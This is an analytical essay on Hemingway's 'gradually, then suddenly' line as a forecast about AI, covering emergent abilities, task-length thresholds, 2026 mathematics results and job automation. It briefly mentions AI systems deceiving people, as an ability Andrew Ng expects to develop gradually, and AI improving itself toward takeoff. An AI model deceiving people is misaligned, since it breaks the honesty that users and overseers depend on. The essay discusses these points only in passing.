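# "Gradually, then suddenly": Hemingway's line as an argument about AI change

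## The line in the novel and how it came to be used about AI

"Gradually and then suddenly" is a line from Ernest Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises* (1926), in which a character uses it to explain how he went bankrupt. Writers on business and technology have borrowed it for changes that build up for a long time with little visible effect and then arrive fast. In the 2020s it became common in discussions of artificial intelligence. People who quote it about AI usually mean that AI systems have improved at a fairly even pace while daily life has mostly carried on as before, and that this may change abruptly. Some are thinking of what AI systems will be able to do, others of jobs, and others of whether humans will stay in control of the systems.

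### The exchange in chapter 13

Some friends are drinking in a café in Pamplona, shortly before the town's bullfighting festival. Mike Campbell tells a story that he warns them does him no credit. He was once invited to a grand dinner where guests were to wear medals. He had never sent for his own, so he asked his tailor to find him some. Nobody wore medals in the end, and Mike gave the borrowed ones away to girls in a night club. The medals belonged to another customer, a military man who had left them for cleaning, and the tailor wrote for months asking for them back. Mike used to pay this tailor a hundred pounds a year to keep him quiet, "So he wouldn't send me any bills," but he went bankrupt right after the incident with the medals.

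"How did you go bankrupt?" asks Bill, another of the party. "Two ways," Mike replies. "Gradually and then suddenly." The joke is that Mike promises two causes but gives two speeds. Bill then asks what brought it on. Mike says it was friends, false friends, and then creditors, adding, "Probably had more creditors than anybody in England." He remembers nothing about the court hearing because he was drunk, as was his lawyer.

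Most later writers print "Gradually, then suddenly," with a comma in place of the "and". The change doesn't affect the meaning, but leaving out the surrounding lines does more harm, because they contain what little Hemingway tells about how the bankruptcy happened. Mike's debts grew, and he paid to keep at least one of them out of his sight. Then something happened that ended in court. Mike blames other people for it, though the novel never describes the day itself. In the next chapter the narrator, Jake Barnes, lies awake thinking about a friendship in much the same terms. He decides that he had been getting something for nothing, and that "The bill always came."

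Mike is also describing a bankruptcy that has already happened, so he can divide the story into a slow part and a fast part. Many people run up debts gradually and never go bankrupt. Someone who quotes the line about AI is usually predicting the fast part from the slow part alone.

### From business strategy to AI

The publisher Tim O'Reilly, whose company had followed the web, open-source software and cloud computing from their beginnings, was early in applying the line to technology, and he applied it very broadly. In January 2019, he wrote in *Gradually, then suddenly* (O'Reilly, 2019) that technological change happens much as Mike's bankruptcy did: small changes accumulate, "and suddenly the world is a different place." He listed nine developments that he thought were in the middle of such a transition, starting with AI. The others included Chinese-financed manufacturing in Africa, precision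 farming, climate change, genetic engineering, online learning, the loss of faith in government, and neural interfaces, which let a person control a computer through nerve signals.

O'Reilly's evidence under these headings is very uneven. He gave figures for mobile payments, $13 trillion a year in China against $50 billion in the United States. For gene sequencing he cited an equivalent of Moore's law, the long-running regular improvement in computer chips. For neural interfaces he described a visit to a company called CTRL-labs, where he watched someone play the game Asteroids without touching a keyboard. He gave no dates, and no level that any of the nine would have to reach before the sudden part began. His forecasts are therefore hard to score afterwards, because a trend that has not changed suddenly may still be in its gradual phase. He was fairly relaxed about AI itself. He expected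 people and machines to work together, and called it a trap to think that AI would replace humans.

Later that year Rita McGrath, who teaches strategy at Columbia Business School, gave the line a more definite meaning. She applied it to the "strategic inflection point", a term from Andy Grove, the former head of the chip maker Intel, for the time when the fundamentals of a business are about to change. In *Seeing Around Corners*, McGrath writes that managers experience such a point as a single moment, but that it develops more like Mike Campbell's bankruptcy, gradually and then suddenly. She had put the line in the book's working title, according to *How to compete in a world of transient advantages* (Voyles, 2019), which reports an interview with her that June. Inflection points, she said in the interview, "bubble along for a long, long time before anybody bothers to pay attention". Her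 example was an electricity company whose performance indicators all measure how it produces and distributes megawatts. None of them would show that customers were starting to install solar panels and wanted to sell power back.

McGrath drew a reassuring lesson from this, telling an audience of software companies that "the good news is you have time" (*Rita McGrath on Seeing Around Corners*, 2019). Early signs exist, so a firm that looks for them can prepare with small experiments. She also warned against moving too early, as traditional retailers did by building expensive online shops in the mid-1990s, when less than half of the United States was online. People who use the line about AI tend to draw the opposite lesson from the same shape of curve, treating the quiet years as a reason for alarm.

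McGrath's own cases only partly fit her explanation. Sears, the American department-store chain, did go bankrupt gradually and then suddenly. But its chief executive, Eddie Lampert, told employees after the filing that he had expected massive change in retail as far back as 2005, and McGrath accepts that he saw it clearly. The trouble at Sears was therefore a failure to act, which better sensors would not have fixed. With Gillette, the difficulty is whether the change was sudden. After the mail-order firm Dollar Shave Club launched in 2011, Gillette's share of the American razor market fell from 70% to 59% by 2015. That is a serious loss for a company used to dominance, but it took four years, and whether four years counts as "suddenly" depends on how quickly the people affected can adjust.

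By the middle of the 2020s, writers were applying the line to AI. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, used it as the title of a July 2024 essay, *Gradually, then Suddenly*, in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He argued that the important moment is when a steadily improving technology becomes good enough for a given use. In March 2025 Gary Grossman of the communications firm Edelman applied the line to AI's effect on employment in a guest article for VentureBeat, with a recession as the likely trigger for sudden change. He took the quotation from McGrath, who had used it on the podcast *Hidden Brain*.

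Andy Jones, who works at the AI company Anthropic, made the same argument without quoting Hemingway in "Horses", a talk he gave in the summer of 2025 and posted that December. In the talk, engines improve slowly, and then American working horses rapidly disappear. Within days, Conffab's *Horses* (2025), a short comment on a website for conference talks, added the quotation as "slowly, then suddenly". The line was by then widely used on other subjects too. In WBUR's *Where do those ubiquitous phrases come from?* (2026), a radio item, the author Ryan Holiday and the presenter Scott Tong chose it as one of two quotations they had been hearing a lot.

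Sceptics quote the line as well. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, opened an August 2026 post, *Two ways it might all fall apart*, with the whole exchange, quoted correctly and including the friends and creditors. Marcus (2026) is writing about a collapse of the AI boom on the stock market. He sees two routes to it, one psychological and one through unpaid bills, but allows that it might come as "a slow fizzle" instead. The line is therefore used both by people who expect AI to transform employment and by people who expect AI companies to run out of money. It isn't evidence for either prediction, so a reader has to look at what each side claims to have measured.

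### The argument behind the quotation

Written out, the case that the line usually stands for has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An underlying measure improves steadily. The underlying measure is whatever quantity the writer is tracking, such as the efficiency of engines, a chess rating, or the accuracy of an AI system at each step of a task.
2. The outcome that people care about does not follow the underlying measure in proportion.
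3. AI is approaching the point at which the outcome moves.
4. So the change will be abrupt, and present calm is little comfort.

Premise 1 can be checked against records, which is easy if the writer names the measure. Premise 2 holds for some outcomes but not others. Burning twice as much coal gives about twice as much heat, but half a bridge is useless. Each effect of AI has to be examined separately to see which example it resembles more.

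The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which the novel does not help to support. Mike knew where his breaking point had been because he had passed it. A writer who applies the argument to the future needs an independent reason to think that the point exists and is close. Even then, the change will be abrupt only if the underlying measure keeps up its pace around that point. If progress slows there, the change could take decades.

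The remark about calm is partly right. If an outcome stays flat until late, a flat outcome today is a poor guide to how far off the change is, and equally poor support for the view that the change is near. But a long calm is some evidence against the view that the break could come at any time. If a break has a 10% chance of arriving each year, independently of other years, the chance of ten quiet years in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Ten quiet years should therefore lower a person's confidence in the 10% estimate, though not by much.

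No prominent writer seems to have attacked the phrase itself, but some dispute the reasoning. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, defends the view that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will work through society much as those of earlier technologies did. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory "will suddenly put us all out of work". He thus denies that one outcome, employment, has a breaking point of the kind premise 3 requires. He makes an exception to his general view for a future discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves.

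### Four reasons why a change may be sudden

The argument does not specify why the outcome should move abruptly. There are at least four possible reasons, and they call for different evidence.

A *threshold* is a level of the underlying measure at which the outcome changes much faster than the measure itself. If a river rises ten centimetres a day against a flood wall two metres high, the town behind the wall stays dry for twenty days and floods on the twenty-first, even though the river rose no faster that day. Mollick's essay depends on this mechanism. To show that it is at work, one needs a smooth record of the measure, a jump in the outcome, and a reason to think that the change in the measure caused the jump.

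With *feedback*, progress speeds up further progress, so the underlying measure accelerates. If a water weed doubles the area it covers every day and fills a pond on day 30, it covers only an eighth of the pond on day 27. The river's height is *m* = *a* + *bt*, a straight line in time *t*, while the weed's area obeys d*m*/d*t* = *km*, so it grows faster the more of it there is. People have feedback in mind when they expect AI to take over the work of improving AI and carry it quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond, a transition known as takeoff. The evidence for feedback would be a bend in the measure, so the record of steady improvement that premise 1 requires is no evidence of it.

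In a *collective reaction*, many people or firms act at once on a situation that has been building up slowly. A bank run is a familiar example. A bank may be weak for years before some depositors hear a rumour one morning and queue for their money. Others see the queue and join it, and by evening the bank has closed, although its loans are no worse than the day before. Someone with data on those loans could tell that the bank was vulnerable, but not when the run would happen. Both routes that Marcus sketches seem to be of this type, and so does Grossman's recession, in which many employers decide to automate at about the same time.

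In *late notice*, the change is gradual throughout and looks sudden only to people who were not watching. An aunt who visits once a year finds that her nephew has shot up, though monthly measurements would show steady growth. This is McGrath's explanation of why established firms get caught out. The technology writer Mark Pesce extends it to the most dramatic forecasts about AI. In The Watershed's *Peri-Singular*, he recalls that the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", once roared at him over dinner for being a gradualist. Pesce accepted the label. A mass extinction that took many thousands of years looks instantaneous in the rocks, and he thinks the apparent speed of a singularity would likewise be "an artifact of the sampling rate". He still uses Hemingway's line as a heading, and admits that by 2026 the pace had begun to overwhelm him too.

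Observing a change more often shows whether it seemed sudden only because people noticed it late. Hourly measurements would show the nephew growing gradually, but the flood would still arrive on a single day.

Writers often switch between these reasons. In the passage that Conffab quotes from Jones, engines improve at a steady 20% a decade, and the sudden change comes when they cross the threshold of being equivalent to horses. The comment underneath attributes the same history first to people's poor grasp of exponential growth and then to a tipping point. These are different explanations, and accepting one gives a reader no particular reason to accept the others.

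Mike Campbell's bankruptcy looks like a collective reaction combined with late notice. He blames a crowd of creditors for bringing it about, and it could surprise him because he had arranged not to see his bills. It is a weak example of a threshold, because a man can owe more than he owns for years as long as nobody asks for the money. He mentions no compound interest, which would have been feedback. Of the writers who quote him about AI, Marcus comes closest to what happens in the book, with his argument about unpaid bills. Mollick's and Jones's arguments both need a threshold, so they would need evidence from elsewhere.

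## Whether steady improvement produces sudden new abilities

Ethan Mollick argues that AI advances through thresholds, as digital cameras did. Digital cameras sold to a small niche until their resolution roughly matched that of a typical Polaroid, then took over the market in a couple of years. Resolution had been rising all along, but most buyers had no use for it until digital pictures could replace the ones they already took. Mollick thinks AI has a great many such thresholds, because the same system can be very good at one task and poor at the next.

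His evidence is mostly his own experience. Early in 2024 he asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to copy data from old documents, and it made mistakes. By July two newer models could do it almost perfectly, and he decided to use them for such work from then on. He writes that threshold crossings like this are hard to measure and that only a few people notice each one. He therefore advises users to keep an "impossibility list" of things that AI cannot quite do, and to retry them with each new model. His own list included writing a satisfying mystery story for the reader to solve.

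Mollick also distinguishes the threshold for impressive output from the threshold for professional use. A new video model had just made him a striking fashion clip, but he had little control over what appeared in it, and the process did not fit the way directors and producers work. He did not expect the model to replace filmmakers soon.

There are two problems with using all this as evidence of sudden change. First, two attempts several months apart can't show whether an ability jumped or improved steadily in between, so steady improvement that he noticed late would explain his experience equally well. Second, sudden changes in many separate tasks may add up to gradual change overall. Suppose a thousand tasks each go from impossible to easy overnight, on dates spread evenly over ten years. Each user would be surprised, but someone counting the tasks would see about two more become easy every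 week. AI as a whole would change suddenly only if many tasks became easy at about the same time.

### A task with a hundred steps

Long tasks give a reason to expect thresholds in AI, which the camera example does not. Suppose that a task has 100 steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that each step has the same chance of a mistake, *e*, independent of the other steps. The chance of finishing is then (1 − *e*)^100. The table starts with an error rate of 10% per step and halves it every year. Its last column gives the length of task that a system with that error rate would finish half the time.

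| Year | Error per step | Success on 100 steps | Steps finished half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8% | 27 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 28% | 55 |
| 4 | 0.625% | 53% | 111 |
| 5 | 0.3125% | 73% | 221 |

For the first two years, a tester would conclude that the system can't do the task, though it is already improving as fast as it ever will. Its success rate then climbs from 8% to 73% over the next three years. That is a short time in a career, but still much slower than the overnight change people often imagine.

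The last column doubles every year from the start, so someone plotting it could have predicted in year 1 that the system would reach 100 steps around year 4. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that the length of task a model can complete grows hyperbolically with its accuracy per step. At high accuracy, the length is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy doubles it, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

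Real models depart from the assumptions because they sometimes correct their own mistakes and their accuracy can change during a task. In *h1* (2025), which chained grade-school maths problems together, a model solved about 83% of single problems. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have solved nearly half of the four-problem chains, but it solved only 6.7%. Training on chains of three raised that to about 15.6%. Carrying results from one problem to the next seems to be a separate skill, and accuracy per step would not show how close a model was to acquiring it.

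### How fast computers overtook people at chess

Andy Jones, whose talk "Horses" compares AI with the engine, also uses chess as an example. According to a summary on jzhao.xyz, a personal website, chess engines gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years, and a grandmaster who won nine games in ten against them was losing nine in ten a decade later. Elo is the standard chess rating system, in which a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point.

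A decade is too short at the rate he gives. A player who scores 90% is rated about 382 Elo points above the opponent, so going from 10% to 90% takes a swing of about 763 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years, the swing would be only 500 points, and the grandmaster who once scored 90% would score about 34% rather than 10%.

Jones's rate itself is about right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates, from weak sources, that the first complete chess program was rated about 800 in 1957, the level of a human beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above any human rating before or since. That is an average gain of 43 points a year over 49 years. Records are better for the later years. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the top program of 1984 a rating of 1631, a little above the average player. Programs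 gained about 58 points a year from then until Rybka in 2006, and nearly 50 a year after that until at least 2020.

At these rates, the grandmaster's reversal would have taken 13 to 18 years, about a third of the whole climb from beginner to champion, so chess does have a threshold, but a wide one. Most people remember a single week in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The match made the change look far more sudden than the ratings do, and it came nine years before the ratings crossed.

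### Jumps that come from the scoring

The main objection to the argument is that a sudden jump in ability can result from how people measure it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng illustrates this with a combination lock in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. Suppose a model must get ten digits right, and its chance of getting each one right rises gradually from 0 to 1. Its chance of getting all ten right stays low at first and then rises sharply. It is 0.1% when the model gets half of the digits right, 11% at 80%, 35% at 90% and 90% at 99%. Anyone who counts correct digits instead sees steady progress. Ng concludes that dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people, will also develop gradually, and that there will be "plenty of time to spot issues in advance."

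Ng was drawing on a dispute about language models that began in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), at Stanford, replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps came from all-or-nothing scores and turn into smooth curves under scores that give partial credit. They also deliberately produced the effect in a model that processes images, a type in which nobody had reported emergent abilities. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the sudden ability appeared as soon as Schaeffer applied an all-or-nothing score.

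This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A lock stays shut if even one digit is wrong. For someone who needs the whole task done and can't repair a partial result, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and the smooth score is useful mainly for forecasting. If an editor can correct the wrong digit, partial credit is the fairer measure. Ng's "plenty of time" also depends on somebody tracking the number of correct digits beforehand and knowing how many the lock has. Both are easy in an example but much harder for an ability such as deception.

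Later research by Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some abilities appear only once a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls below a certain level. This threshold remained even with smooth scores. However, loss doesn't reliably predict a model's abilities. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), cites two models that predict text equally well but differ greatly in what they can do.

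The most informative experiments are in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The training was repeated from hundreds of random starting points, known as seeds. At many model sizes, some runs did well, others failed, and few fell in between. The same two clusters appeared when performance was measured with a smooth score. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models got larger, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size, as is usual, would have seen a sudden breakthrough at a size that depended partly on luck. The models also needed more than one layer, since no single-layer model succeeded, however wide it was.

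Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of sudden new abilities. They studied models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each, on simple skills such as continuing a repeated sequence. A model's probability for the right answer stayed close to zero, then jumped between one saved version and the next. The timing varied with the seed, but the jump came earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses. Some attention heads, the units that carry out this mechanism, switched from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on the relevant words. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of just 16 heads from the version after the jump into the version before it, the earlier version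 gained most of the ability.

Both teams studied narrow skills in models that were tiny compared with commercial chatbots, which depend on a very large number of such skills. Even if each skill appears suddenly, a chatbot's overall performance can improve smoothly if the jumps come at different times.

### Sixty thousand ratings of office work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT research group FutureTech, is the largest attempt to find out which of two patterns AI progress follows in ordinary work. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, and then does the same with the next length. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at short and long tasks alike.

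The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks and kept those on which a language model might reduce the time needed by at least 10%. An AI model then wrote 12,078 realistic examples covering 6,648 of these tasks. Each example went to five of 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. In more than 60,000 ratings, the models reached that level 60% of the time, reached the quality of an average worker 49.7% of the time, and did better than average 27% of the time.

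To tell a wave from a tide, the researchers fitted the equation

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + β log₁₀ *T*,

where *p* is the chance of success and *T* is the time the task would take a person. A strongly negative β means that success collapses as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in the model brings a whole band of tasks within reach at once. They found a β of −0.27. Starting from 60%, making a task ten times longer costs only about 6.6 percentage points. Data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems mainly on software and research tasks, give −1.08, and at that slope the same change would cut success from 60% to about 34%. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every length. On tasks of an hour and a half, the leading models went from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025, and across all lengths the failure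 rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, they will succeed at 88% to 97% of most such tasks by 2030.

Mertens finds steady improvement reassuring, telling Murray in *How will AI automation hit* that "this gives us time". The paper is more cautious. If AI improves at every kind of work, workers have few other jobs to move to, and the data measure what models can do when given everything they need, not what firms have adopted.

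The design may also have removed much of what makes long tasks hard. The examples were about 150 words long and contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. Suppose a report takes someone ten hours because the facts are scattered over many files and only a colleague knows half of them. Once the facts are in the prompt, little of that work remains. The researchers interpret β as reflecting how many steps depend on earlier ones, so tasks without long chains should give a flat slope. They acknowledge that the study excludes work with files, software or repeated conversations. They argue that the word limit, if anything, should have hurt the longer tasks and made the slope steeper. The finding is good evidence of a tide in self-contained writing and analysis, but weaker evidence about whole projects. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation,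 and an unnamed technology company paid for the research.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

The newest model in the FutureTech study dates from August 2025. What AI did in mathematics a year later looks much more like a wave. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero in the strip with real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2, and earlier proofs had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the strip's edge. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic,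 working with the company's internal models, resolved the hypothesis itself.

Mathematicians were surprised. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which Proofs and Prompts collected in the first days, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of the zeta result as "complete science fiction". In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times, one mathematician says that a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal", the field's most famous prize. One of the October proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

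Earlier measures had shown AI getting closer to solving problems that no human had solved. In July 2025, models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that in the same month the best model solved 6.3% of the research-level problems in FrontierMath, a test built by the research group Epoch AI, and most other leading models solved none. By the end of the year, AI systems were solving problems meant for top experts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announced a new test made up of unsolved problems and said AI would likely solve some of them "soon". In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and more such results followed in July and August.

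Someone following these reports could have predicted the direction of what came in October, but not its date or size. The last careful measurement before then was *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom. It tested five models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each model had $300 to spend on proving or disproving each problem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The best model solved two problems (3%), and the other four solved none.

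That result looks like year 1 of the hundred-step table, when a score near zero is almost no guide to how far off success is. But the October success rate was not very high either. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so 372 results is about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. Leech and colleagues put the average cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 a problem, a range that includes the $300 in the Erdős test. The comparison is loose, because the two sets of problems differ and having to write every proof in Lean made the Erdős test harder. It does suggest that much of the shock came from the number of problems posed, since a success rate of a few per cent gives two solutions in a set of 68 and hundreds in a set of 4,000.

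OpenAI also published everything at once. Several of the papers are dated late September, and mathematicians would have been less surprised if they had seen them one by one. Scale and timing don't explain the zeta result, however. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for that result, as it did for the rest, and nothing in the earlier scores suggested a proof of that depth. The models may also have started to improve faster during 2026, in which case the underlying measure was not steady and a threshold is only part of the explanation. Nobody has published anything like an error rate per step for mathematical research, so the available evidence isn't enough to separate these causes.

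By 29 October, people had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, with or without AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page. That is a quarter of the set in about two months, but it can't be compared directly with the 3% because the count includes solutions found by any method and on any budget.

An unreliable AI system can also be more useful in mathematics than in most office work. When a computer can check a proof, failed attempts waste little more than computing time, and a theorem needs proving only once, so a system that fails nine times in ten can still transform the subject. An office using a system with the same failure rate would have to pay someone to find the one good answer in ten, and to do it again for the next customer. Even at the 60% success rate in the FutureTech study, a person would still have to read everything. The success rate at which AI becomes useful can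 therefore be very low in one field and close to 100% in another, even if the systems are improving at the same pace in both.

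## Whether jobs will disappear suddenly

In "Horses", Andy Jones applies the threshold argument to his own job. Staff at Anthropic used to answer about 4,000 questions a month from colleagues. Then the company's AI model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them, and within six months Jones was getting 80% fewer questions. He writes that horses had longer, because engines improved for two centuries before 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

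AI took over one of Jones's tasks, but he kept his job. His employer had built the software, so it was about as fast an adopter as one could find. His case is good evidence that AI can take over a task within months, but whether jobs disappear as quickly depends on what other tasks they involve and on what happens to demand.

### How fast the horses went

Official counts don't support a 90% fall between 1930 and 1950. The US Department of Agriculture's table *Horses and Mules* shows that the number of these animals on farms fell by 60% in that period. It took from 1920 to 1959 for the number to fall by nearly 90%.

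| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Change since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −6.3 million (−25%) |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | −5.0 million (−26%) |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −6.3 million (−45%) |
| 1959 | 2.9 million | −4.7 million (−61%) |

The table leaves out horses in towns. Farms lost a fairly steady five or six million horses a decade. The decline looks faster towards the end only because the same loss is a larger share of a smaller herd.

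Engines matched horses at different times for different kinds of farm work, so the decline of horses lasted forty years. Many farms used both for a long time, which Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, attribute largely to the technical limits of early tractors. Tractors first replaced horses on large machines that needed several animals, according to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959). In 1956 some farmers still used horses for lighter work such as planting.

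Counts of horses and mules somewhat understate how fast farms stopped relying on them, though. By 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year. Csorba also records that inspected slaughterhouses took only 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940. Most of the others presumably died and were never replaced.

### Whether people are like horses

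In *What About The Horses?*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons why people should fare better than horses did. First, engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were better by about the same factor at everything. AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better, or worse, at others, which leaves room to specialise. Second, new technology also makes people more productive, whereas horses couldn't use tractors. Third, people own the AI systems and will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make.

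*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows that similar optimism about horses was right for a very long time. A horse towing a canal boat could pull about 50 times as much as one with a cart, yet canals didn't reduce the overall demand for horses. Within three years, railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one, but they also created work for horses in local haulage to and from stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. It declined only once the internal combustion engine could do nearly all the work horses did.

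The essay also replies to Tabarrok's point about specialising. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough one acre or carry goods for 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plough five acres or carry 50 ton-miles. The tractor is five times better at ploughing and ten times better at carrying. With three acres to plough, giving one acre to the horse frees the tractor to carry another 10 ton-miles. The horse is therefore useful, but if those 10 ton-miles earn less than its daily upkeep, the farmer is better off without it. Likewise, imperfect substitution ensures that a worker has something to do, but the work may pay less than a living wage.

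In a simple model of Tabarrok's second point, posted in the comments under the essay, wages hold up only if technology that helps people work improves at least a third as fast as technology that replaces them. If full automation improved by 10% a year, tools for human workers would have to improve by about 3.3%, and nobody knows whether they would. Tabarrok says his argument could fail if fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence took over many jobs but did little to improve other technology or raise incomes.

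None of this settles how fast a change would come. But horses also had a long record of steady employment before machines replaced them, which is a reason to give less weight to the same kind of record for human workers.

### How employment can hold and then collapse

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that the effect of automation on an occupation depends mainly on the elasticity of demand (how much more people buy when the price falls) and the number of tasks in the job. If ten workers each make one calculator a day and new tools let each make ten, the firm needs only one worker unless it can sell more calculators. The number of tasks matters because a worker who loses one of twenty tasks still has nineteen to do, while a worker whose job is a single task has none.

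Suppose a job consists of ten equal tasks, machines cost nothing, and the product's price is proportional to the labour time in it. If people still do a share *h* of the work, each unit takes *h* times as much labour as before and sells for *h* times the old price. With a demand elasticity of *e*, buyers want *h*^(−*e*) times as many units. Employment is the labour per unit multiplied by the number of units, so it becomes *h* × *h*^(−*e*) = *h*^(1−*e*) times its old level.

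| Tasks automated | Employment, *e* = 0.5 | Employment, *e* = 1 | Employment, *e* = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 71 | 100 | 141 |
| 8 | 45 | 100 | 224 |
| 9 | 32 | 100 | 316 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When demand responds weakly to lower prices, employment declines throughout, and workers get plenty of warning. With an elasticity of 1, employment stays flat until the last task is automated. With an elasticity of 1.5, the occupation grows to more than three times its original size just before it disappears. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted unemployment of 10% to 20% within one to five years. He has since said of the stage before the last task is automated that if AI does 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job."

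The collapse would probably be less abrupt than in the example. With an elasticity of 1.5, automating nine tasks triples employment only if customers buy 32 times as much as before, and few products have a market like that. As buyers got closer to having all they wanted, demand would respond less to price cuts, and employment would start to fall before the last task was automated. Real machines also cost money, firms adopt them at different times, and new tasks appear. The example ignores where the workers go next, which matters most for the economy as a whole.

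Imas adds two effects that could make a job's end more sudden. He uses a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's output is the quality of every task multiplied together, and a worker with fewer tasks can spend longer on each. If a machine takes over five of ten tasks, the worker's quality on each of the other five doubles. Total output then rises even if the machine does its tasks only slightly more than half as well as the worker did, so partial automation can raise the worker's value. But as fewer tasks remain, the firm also has more reason to automate them. Paying $10 million to automate one task looks like a poor investment if nineteen others still need a person, and a much better one if that task is the last. An unsigned reader comment under the essay concludes that such workers will keep gaining value and then suddenly lose it.

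Imas is therefore more worried about truck drivers than about management consultants, even though AI can already do more of a consultant's work. About three million Americans drive trucks, and a long-haul driver's job is mostly driving.

### From one occupation to the whole economy

When one occupation collapses while others are hiring, its workers can move to those other occupations. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects AI to go through a phase like this, as earlier automation did. A second phase would begin once AI agents could do all the work without people in so many fields that displaced workers had nowhere to move. He guesses that the two phases might be about five years apart. He expects a gap because it is hard to train AI to do the last parts of many jobs, the physical world is hard for AI, and political resistance will slow adoption.

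The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have modelled a similar path, in which wages rise and then collapse. In Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed*, how quickly workers are affected depends on whether computing power or the technology arrives last. If AI can already do a job but there isn't enough computing power to run it everywhere, people lose the work slowly. If computing power is plentiful but AI can't do the job yet, firms adopt it as soon as it can, and workers suddenly lose their jobs or see their pay drop.

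Restrepo disagrees with the more pessimistic models about where wages end up. He argues that a representative group of workers could always leave the AI economy and produce what they produced before AI, so average wages can't end up lower than they were. But his model contains only labour and computing power. People who left would also need land and equipment, and AI might have made those too expensive.

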